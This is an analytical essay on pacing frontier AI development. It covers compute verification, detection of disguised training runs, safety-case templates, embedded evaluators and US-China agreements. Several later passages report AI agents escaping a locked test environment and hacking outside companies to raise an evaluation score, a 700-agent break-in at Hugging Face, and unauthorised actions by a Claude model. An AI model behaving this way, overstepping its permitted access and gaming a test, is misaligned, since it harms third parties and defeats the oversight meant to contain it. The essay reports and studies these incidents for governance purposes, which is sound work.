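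Taps also raise the question of whose electronics to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for recording a cluster's traffic without relying on any processor that both sides must trust. It estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The design provides raw evidence but does not specify which work an agreement should allow.

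Sensors that measure electrical current have produced the clearest published result so far. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned how the current behaved during permitted work, which here meant answering users' requests or sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

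This approach has two advantages for rivals. The probe measures only current, so it should reveal much less about a model than a copy of the network traffic would. The program also needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson notes that earlier detectors trained on such examples were about 97% accurate in ordinary use, but some caught fewer than half of the cases when the work was disguised in a new way.

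However, Kimpson tested one chip running a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of that recording, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. A corrupted recording was worse, because the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore need close control over how the operator's chips behaved during the recording.

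One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for one chip, but the same rate across 100,000 chips would also produce more than 11,000 an hour. The per-chip rate is itself unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could investigate only when many chips raise alarms at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together. Somebody would still have to decide how many simultaneous alarms justify an investigation. A higher threshold would spare honest operators some needless investigations but make cheating easier to hide.

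### Recomputing a sample of the work

To check whether a detailed record is true, inspectors could rerun random parts of the job on computers they trust and see whether the results match. A match is good evidence that the declared program and data produced the declared model, although Baker and colleagues want further tests to rule out records fabricated to pass this check.

Exact repetition is hard because AI chips can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. The workshop report describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that overcomes this problem for models answering requests. Methods for proving how a developer trained a model are less advanced, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as still requiring research and development.

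Governments have to decide how likely inspectors should be to catch cheating, and that determines how much of a training run inspectors must recompute. Suppose a training record consists of many equal segments, 0.1% of them are false, and recomputing a false segment always exposes it. Inspectors who recompute *n* random segments have a 1 − 0.999^*n* chance of finding at least one false one. In Gan's model of a monitored pause, a 32% chance of detection was enough to deter a rational cheater. Inspectors would need to recompute fewer than 400 segments to reach that chance here, and about 3,000 to reach 95%.

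Recomputation checks the work that a company has declared. To rule out other work, inspectors would also have to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs used 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 would equal about 280 chips running all month, which is far too few for a large training run. This calculation works only if inspectors know how many chips there are and how heavily they were used, so they also need the chip lists and the sensors.

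Recomputation requires access to more valuable secrets than the other four steps, because somebody has to load the company's model, code and data onto another computer. Baker and colleagues, like Harack, suggest a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, and the inspected country would control what left the building, ideally little more than a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure like this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might eventually do the checking, since the parties could wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards. The governments would still need to agree on how much information could leave, and on what the inspectors could do if a pass or a fail was not enough.

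A zero-knowledge proof might avoid moving the data. It is a mathematical proof that a computer carried out a particular calculation, and it keeps the inputs secret. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the calculation itself. But the workshop report says researchers have been closing the gap, and that real-time proofs for the largest models are becoming plausible in the coming years.

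The claim closest to being verifiable in practice is a modest one about which version of a model is running. Verifying it would let an auditor confirm that the model serving customers is the one that passed a safety test. Companies have their own reason to want this, because it would help them notice tampering, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype. The tool could therefore arrive without any agreement between rivals, although it would not help them learn about the next model a rival is training.

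### Investigating what does not match

Checks will sometimes find discrepancies, and a faulty sensor, a badly described job and a secret training run may all produce the same one. Baker and colleagues list responses in order of increasing severity: inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks there, demand that the operator temporarily pause the machines, or have partial penalties imposed.

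Verifiers could also talk to the people who develop the models. Papers on leading models list hundreds of contributors or more, such as 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A violation known to that many people would be hard to keep secret, but one might involve only a small, loyal group, and AI is taking over some of the work that used to require human researchers.

An investigation can explain a discrepancy or turn it into strong evidence of cheating. It may also expose more than any routine check, because inspectors pursue the problem wherever the evidence takes them. The methods are old and ready to use, but foreign inspectors can use them in AI data centres only if a government grants them the right. Even a thorough investigation may leave doubt, as in the dispute over China's alleged nuclear test in 2020. The parties would need to agree on who decides whether to treat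 the remaining doubt as a breach.

### Six layers and their gaps

Baker and colleagues outline how each of their six layers could address all four of the inspectors' questions. Using several layers together would make cheating harder, since a method that defeats one might not work on the others.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Designs that can withstand attack by a state, and their adoption by chipmakers |
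| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | A way to confirm from the traffic that only the declared job ran |
| Physical sensors, with recomputation | Power use and similar signals, compared with the declared work | Accurate predictions of the power a job should use, and better tests for false records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Unclear effectiveness, which depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
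| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Unclear effectiveness, which depends on how well people can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepted messages, informants and cyber intelligence | Evidence that other countries find hard to check |

Baker and colleagues expect the three layers that rely on people to need relatively little preparation, and the three technical ones to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. They do not estimate how many years each layer needs. Scher and Thiergart give an estimate for one device, a version of the secure processor that Petrie and colleagues would place beside each AI chip. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated records from such processors as requiring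 research and development.

Lack of money is probably part of the reason. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for this kind of hardware in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms after an announcement in 2025. These sums are tiny compared with the price of the chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a design proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, also blames a lack of shared vision about what the field should build.

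Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on that together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how the US and China could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each could check. It distinguishes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by their plain meaning, these labels fit the methods above fairly well. Inspections and interviews are oversight, recomputation and cryptography supply proof, and chip features, taps and sensors are infrastructure.

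The joint authorship matters more than the labels, because Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American design for a monitoring device but might trust one that specialists from both countries have tested. Shih and colleagues discuss how to do such research in a way both sides can trust. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The paper's publication does not commit either government to anything.

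### The pilots

Two companies are trying to turn the separate methods into working systems. Amodo, which hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to confirm that a computer has wiped its memory.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot on 16 H100s in two servers at a government-funded research institute. The chips will do real work while Lucid tests claims about where they are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's own specialists will attack the system using a plan Lucid does not see in advance, and they will publish the results even if the system fails. The project has 18 months.

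This division of labour is the pilot's best feature, because a company that tests its own product has an incentive to go easy on it. It also addresses a weakness in the field. Lucid cites a status report in which Amodo found significant progress on algorithms but graded the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". Independent testers had not started attacking recomputation systems.

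The two companies' accounts of their pilots so far give targets but no results. One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That is less than two chips' worth of work on 16 chips, but on 100,000 chips it could hide the work of 10,000, enough for a training run that many proposed agreements would forbid. Better sensors or recomputation would have to reduce that error.

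Lucid acknowledges that "sixteen GPUs is not a frontier cluster" and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling to 100,000 chips. Its system can't check chips that nobody has declared or fitted with monitoring equipment, and it can reduce information leaks but not eliminate them. Success would show that a complete system can survive a competent attack in one building. That would be real progress, but a government would need much more before relying on such a system against another government.

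### Disclosing how companies divide their compute

Companies could use some of the same methods without waiting for a treaty. In Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the AI Futures Project proposes that AI companies regularly disclose what they use their chips for and let an independent auditor check the figures. They would then shift computing away from research that makes AI more capable. The process has three parts:

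1. The company logs every job with details such as the user, the type of chip and the hours it took.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they helped to make AI more capable. The company adjusts for the different speeds of its chips and estimates how much of its capacity was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals.

In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, while 7% sits idle. Systems that watch for misuse and research that does little for capabilities, such as some safety work, take 4% each. After a reallocation, capabilities research might take 19% and serving customers 51%. The company would still be earning money from its chips, so this kind of slowdown is cheaper than switching them off.

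Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems can improve AI by themselves. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable arrangement. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

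A percentage cap on capabilities research becomes less restrictive as a company's total computing grows. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% at first removes more than three-quarters of the computing used for this research. But once the company's total computing has grown a little more than fourfold, 15% of it equals the amount the research used before the cap. To prevent this, the cap would have to fall over time, or a second limit would have to cover total computing.

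The harder problem is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit that the term is hard to define precisely. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and easier to sell. Two honest companies might classify the same experiment differently, and a competitor would suspect the one that reported the lower figure for capabilities research. An auditor can confirm how many hours an experiment took, but someone still has to decide how to classify it and where to set the cap.

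Disclosure could either ease race pressure or increase it. Larsen and Dean hope that it would let a company prove it was slowing down, and that others would then follow. This is plausible if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would rather hold back as long as its rivals do. But rivals could also combine the disclosed share with outside estimates of a company's total computing to work out how much it was putting into new capabilities. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge sometimes made closely matched teams more reckless. Publishing the figures before anyone has agreed to a cap is therefore riskier than publishing them afterwards, when they mainly show who is keeping to it.

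### When the same chips can do more

Every method so far measures chips or the computing they do, on the assumption that more computing means a more capable and possibly more dangerous model. Better algorithms weaken that link by reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. Suppose that amount halves each year, and an agreement forbids any training run that needs more than 40,000 chips for three months. Two years later, 40,000 chips could train a model that would originally have needed 160,000. To keep the original limit on ability, the parties would have to lower the threshold to 10,000 chips, about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, and to 5,000 a year later.

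Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. This progress also makes measurement errors more serious, because an amount of computing too small to matter one year may be enough for a dangerous model a few years later. Baker and colleagues therefore expect devices outside the chips, such as taps and sensors, to be most useful in the early stages of an agreement.

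Baker and colleagues accept that an agreement probably can't keep a given ability out of reach forever, because chips also become faster and more numerous. They think verification should aim to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If preparing defences took longer than expected, governments could limit chip production or even some of the experiments that lead to better algorithms, at a high cost. Engineers can estimate how much computing a dangerous model needs this year, but someone must have the authority to lower the computing threshold when that estimate falls, including for companies that have already bought their chips.

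## Whether safety cases and shared evaluations slow AI companies

Safety cases and shared evaluations examine an AI model rather than the computing behind it. AI companies now publish arguments that resemble safety cases, and outsiders have reviewed some of them. Several leading companies slowed down in 2026, but there is no clear example of a slowdown caused by a standard shared between companies.

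### From claim to evidence

Safety cases come from older industries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965, and engineers keep a case up to date for the whole life of a system. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission to operate. AI companies have mostly adopted safety cases without such a regulator.

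Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for arguing that a model adds little to the danger of cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. The template is for an "inability argument", meaning that the model is too weak to do serious harm even without safeguards. It leads from a broad claim to a test result:

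1. The developer claims that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into familiar kinds, which it can test for, and new kinds, which it may not foresee. For the new kinds, it commits to watching how people use the model, revising the case if a new danger appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency.
2. For familiar attacks, the developer describes specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the attacks that need the least skill, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
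3. Nobody can safely test an attack on a real power grid, so the developer chooses tasks that stand in for one. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text.
4. The developer measures how well people of different skill levels do without the model. The claim holds if the model does not raise a non-expert to the next level, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
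5. The developer runs the tests and shows that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, for instance by giving it tools and extra training.

Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the tasks with only an internet search, and apprentices solve 30%. If non-experts solve 18% with the model's help, the result supports the claim. If the testers then give the model better tools and their score rises to 33%, the claim fails, and so does the broader claim that depends on it.

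Goemans and colleagues also want developers to list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Two of their examples are effects of race pressure. Evaluators under commercial pressure may be tempted to pick tasks the model does badly, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market. Outside experts could check the choice of tasks, but the template gives nobody the power to withdraw a model. Goemans and colleagues leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a value judgement.

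The inability argument no longer works for the strongest models. Axios reports that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. A developer can't plausibly call such a model too weak to help an attacker. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will reliably behave well, and both are harder to show. Even for weaker systems, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sound.

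### How caution could pay

A shared template could still reduce race pressure by making caution easier to practice and easier to see. A company that uses one doesn't have to invent its own method, and customers, employees and journalists can compare its safety case with a competitor's.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a broader version of this idea, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Competitors can copy published safety techniques, and they may have to match a practice that attracts good staff. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always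 become much more interested in the practice.

Such rewards could change the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual restraint was worth 3 to each company and racing alone was worth 4. Suppose recruits and customers give any company that holds back an advantage worth 1.5. Holding back alongside a cautious rival is then worth 4.5, more than the 4 from racing alone, but holding back against a racing rival is worth only 1.5, less than the 2 from racing too. This is an assurance game, in which each company does best by matching the other's choice. If the advantage were worth more than 2, each would hold back whatever the other did.

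However, recruits and customers may reward safety practices that take little time. They can easily see that a company has published a safety policy, which hardly affects its training schedule. Delaying a model for three months sets the company back much more, and customers may buy from a competitor instead.

Company safety policies fit this pattern. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. The frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The race to the top can evidently spread a practice. However, Anthropic later weakened the most demanding promise in its original policy, which was to pause if its safety measures fell behind.

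Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei partly accepts.

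### The case against pacing by safety case

Some people in the AI industry want safety cases to control the pace of development directly. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026) argues against this scheme in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog.

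Westover's first objection is that pausing only when deployment would cause direct harm is too late. Even with a perfect test for such harm, a company that paused only when a model failed could still build powerful models and keep them to itself, and spies could steal the models or the methods behind them. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as quickly as the driver expects.

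Waiting to slow down would also make coordination harder. A company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, gives others reason to believe it is serious. A promise to stop at some unknown future point is less convincing, and by then there may be too little time to negotiate with other countries.

The second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety.

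Westover would rather restrict AI research itself, for example with limits on computing like those Larsen and Dean propose. Such limits don't require anyone to prove that a particular model is safe.

Defenders of safety cases can answer the first objection by proposing that companies make the case earlier. Goemans and colleagues designed their template for deployment decisions, but they expected later safety cases to also help developers decide whether to start or continue training. Amodei now wants companies to assess security and other risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. These assessments would cover theft and move the first check to well before deployment.

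The second objection is harder to answer. If nobody can make a sound case that a dangerous model is safe, a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer should block that model. Westover lists pausing for too long among the scheme's lesser risks, which could happen only if auditors sometimes refused approval. Whether the scheme approves business as usual therefore depends largely on how independent the auditors are and whether anyone will enforce a refusal. This defense of safety cases relies on an institution, and auditors with that kind of authority over AI companies do not yet exist.

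The two sides are closer than they first appear. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block models. Lifland expects the judgements to be disputed but thinks they would be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether assessments of individual models should determine how fast AI development proceeds.

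An outside review of one of Anthropic's safety arguments gives some support to both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the argument inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on this argument alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

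METR's review showed that the argument was poor, but it appeared in May, when Opus 4.6 was already on the market, and did not slow the company. Some of the reassuring evidence existed only because people had been using the model. A rule requiring an adequate safety case before release might have delayed it.

### When rivals share a test

A shared evaluation could slow several companies at once if they agreed in advance how to respond to a bad result. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes such a scheme. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that company would pause some of its research and development, and the others would pause related work after being told of the failure. They would resume once they had studied the danger, taken precautions and met certain safety thresholds. In the weakest of the proposal's four versions, only public pressure would enforce the agreement.

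OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models in 2025 without making any such agreement, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes.

The exercise showed that direct competitors could let each other test their models for faults and publish the findings. It had little chance of slowing either company, because the models were already on sale, each company used its own tests, and they had not agreed on a score at which either would stop.

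Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. Having a single assessor makes it easier to compare the companies than four separate reports would. But METR could only publish its findings, and a company that did badly could keep working at the same speed.

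### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies also take competition into account. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic had to pause training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic (2026) presented the third version of the policy, released in February 2026, as a way to improve transparency and accountability. PC Gamer reported that this version dropped explicit references to pausing.

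Under its new policy, Anthropic should still delay development and deployment as needed while it is ahead of its rivals, until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It no longer has to wait once it loses that lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, in April 2025, it added a clause reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed. It also promised to announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

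Both clauses show the limits of voluntary standards. OpenAI's clause lets a careless competitor affect how careful OpenAI has to be. Anthropic's clause lets the company use a lead to work on safety, but a company that is two months ahead can wait only about two months before losing its lead, and companies that are almost level can't wait long at all.

Such clauses have a reasonable defence. If a cautious company stopped while others continued, it might lose its influence without making anyone safer. A company might also break an unconditional promise that became too burdensome, so a conditional one could be more believable. In an assurance game, holding back only if others do is a sensible strategy, but each company still needs some way to know what the others are doing.

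### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, are supposed to provide that knowledge. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He called them the key step in making promises about pacing verifiable.

The arrangement gave evaluators more independence than before. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days to run its own tests and relied mostly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

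Anthropic announced the new arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under it, METR has employee-like access and publishes its own risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

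In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Embedded evaluators spread from one company to another within weeks, which looks like a race to the top, but AI companies had also pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, which may have contributed.

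Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published evaluation. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing.

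That explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how competition limits what evaluators can share. Publishing the evidence might help rivals go faster, while withholding it requires them to trust METR's judgement. The main finding may not have calmed anyone either, since an evaluator can reassure a company that its rival is slowing down only if that is true. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic's AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

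METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR could publish this disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

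The rules for embedded evaluation are still unsettled. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced its partnership with the consulting firm, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This gives management less control over who checks its work, but the evaluators still depend on the company for access.

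### What slowed companies in 2026

The US government caused some of the clearest delays. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that its capabilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. That assessment delayed the release because officials had the power to act on it. The government was restricting models with few rules and little transparency, so companies had no common standard to read in advance.

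Accidents caused other delays. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company was reacting to the break-ins rather than to a failing score on the evaluation. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

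Anthropic's leaders chose to delay training the company's next model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

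Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's modelling suggests that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects that research to recover some of the lost time. A company can therefore lose a meaningful part of its commercial lead through a delay that does little to postpone the danger. The estimate excludes the value of better security and of the example set for other companies.

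Safety standards did play a part in Anthropic's decisions. Besides delaying pretraining, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This comes close to pacing by safety case, but Anthropic set the standard itself and could decide when it had met it. METR's report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research appeared 25 days before Amodei's announcement and may have influenced him, but he did not give it as a reason for the delay.

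Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the pretraining delay changed Anthropic's plans. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company might have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to check this more directly. If they confirmed that the company had given up time it would otherwise have used, competitors would have a better reason to match the delay, though they could still choose not to.

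## Whether institutions for AI can act in time

Other AI companies could ignore Anthropic's delay because nobody had the right to make them match it. People who think only institutions can restrain a race believe an institution should have that right. But a proposed regulator can't restrain anyone until it exists, just as a technical tool has no effect until someone builds it. Institutions should therefore meet the same standard as tools. They have to change what a company or state gains by racing, and do so soon enough to matter.

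### A diagnosis of deadlock

Chatham House, a British institute that studies international affairs, considers binding coordination on AI difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions. It thinks durable governance may emerge only after a crisis, once governments clearly have more to lose from inaction than from coordination.

The United States and China each have a reason to refuse an enforceable agreement. The American government can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it sees little to gain from one that constrains them. China cannot accept outside access to its models' confidential weights or to the way its companies train them. Better verification tools could help with China's objection, since a method that revealed only whether a company had complied would keep the weights secret. They would help much less with the American objection, which isn't about secrecy.

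International bodies mostly lack the power to overcome such reluctance. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but it generally cannot overrule its members, and it usually works by consensus, which tends to weaken its agreements. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, but Chatham House says European politicians are moving away from safety and towards competitiveness.

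Companies also far outspend the agencies that might regulate them. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. The EU allocated €1 billion to enforcing and implementing the AI Act, less than those companies spend in a day. In 2023 the British government promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major AI companies spend in a week. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels reportedly reached $175 million in 2025, up by more than half in four years.

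These comparisons overstate regulators' disadvantage, because a regulator needs expert staff and the right to demand information but doesn't need to match a company's spending on data centres. A more serious problem is that agencies are short of both the staff and the legal rights, and rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Legal power may matter more than money, since OpenAI and Anthropic both complied with the American government's restrictions on their models in 2026, although both had the funds to resist.

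A hack in July 2026 partly tested the prediction about a crisis. A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of September, the White House had a voluntary accord with AI companies, and the United States and China had plans for an alert channel. Neither gave anyone the authority to slow a developer down. The prediction could still be right, since the hack may have done too little damage to count as a crisis. But it is unclear how much damage would be enough, and whether governments could still act effectively afterwards.

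### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The summit therefore produced nothing on AI that anyone could check or enforce.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The next day, however, both governments said they would set up the notification channel and hold a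 dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

An alert channel could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires the two countries only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents would help each government find out early what had happened and whether the other had intended it.

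But a promise to report one's own accidents is hard to verify, because silence could mean either that a government has had none or that it is hiding one. In mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier direct lines between the two countries have been unreliable. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

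The channel is also not meant to slow anyone down. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expects "little will change" in the competition. He also notes that the plan leaves out the private sector, which is a practical weakness because a company will usually know about an incident before its government does. The dialogue is also supposed to cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This might lead to a shared evaluation, but two governments can know the same test without running it or showing each other the results.

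In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement's scope is unclear because he referred both to "any military decisions" and to only "major" actions. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

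Outsiders would find the military agreement extremely hard to check. They would need to know whether an officer had considered a decision or simply approved a computer's recommendation, and the evidence would be inside some of each country's most secret systems. Neither government has announced a penalty for a breach. The agreement may still be worth having if it makes accidental war less likely. But Bessent told reporters that it had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

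### Bargaining with trade

If neither the United States nor China can be forced to slow down, one of them might be paid or pressured to. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

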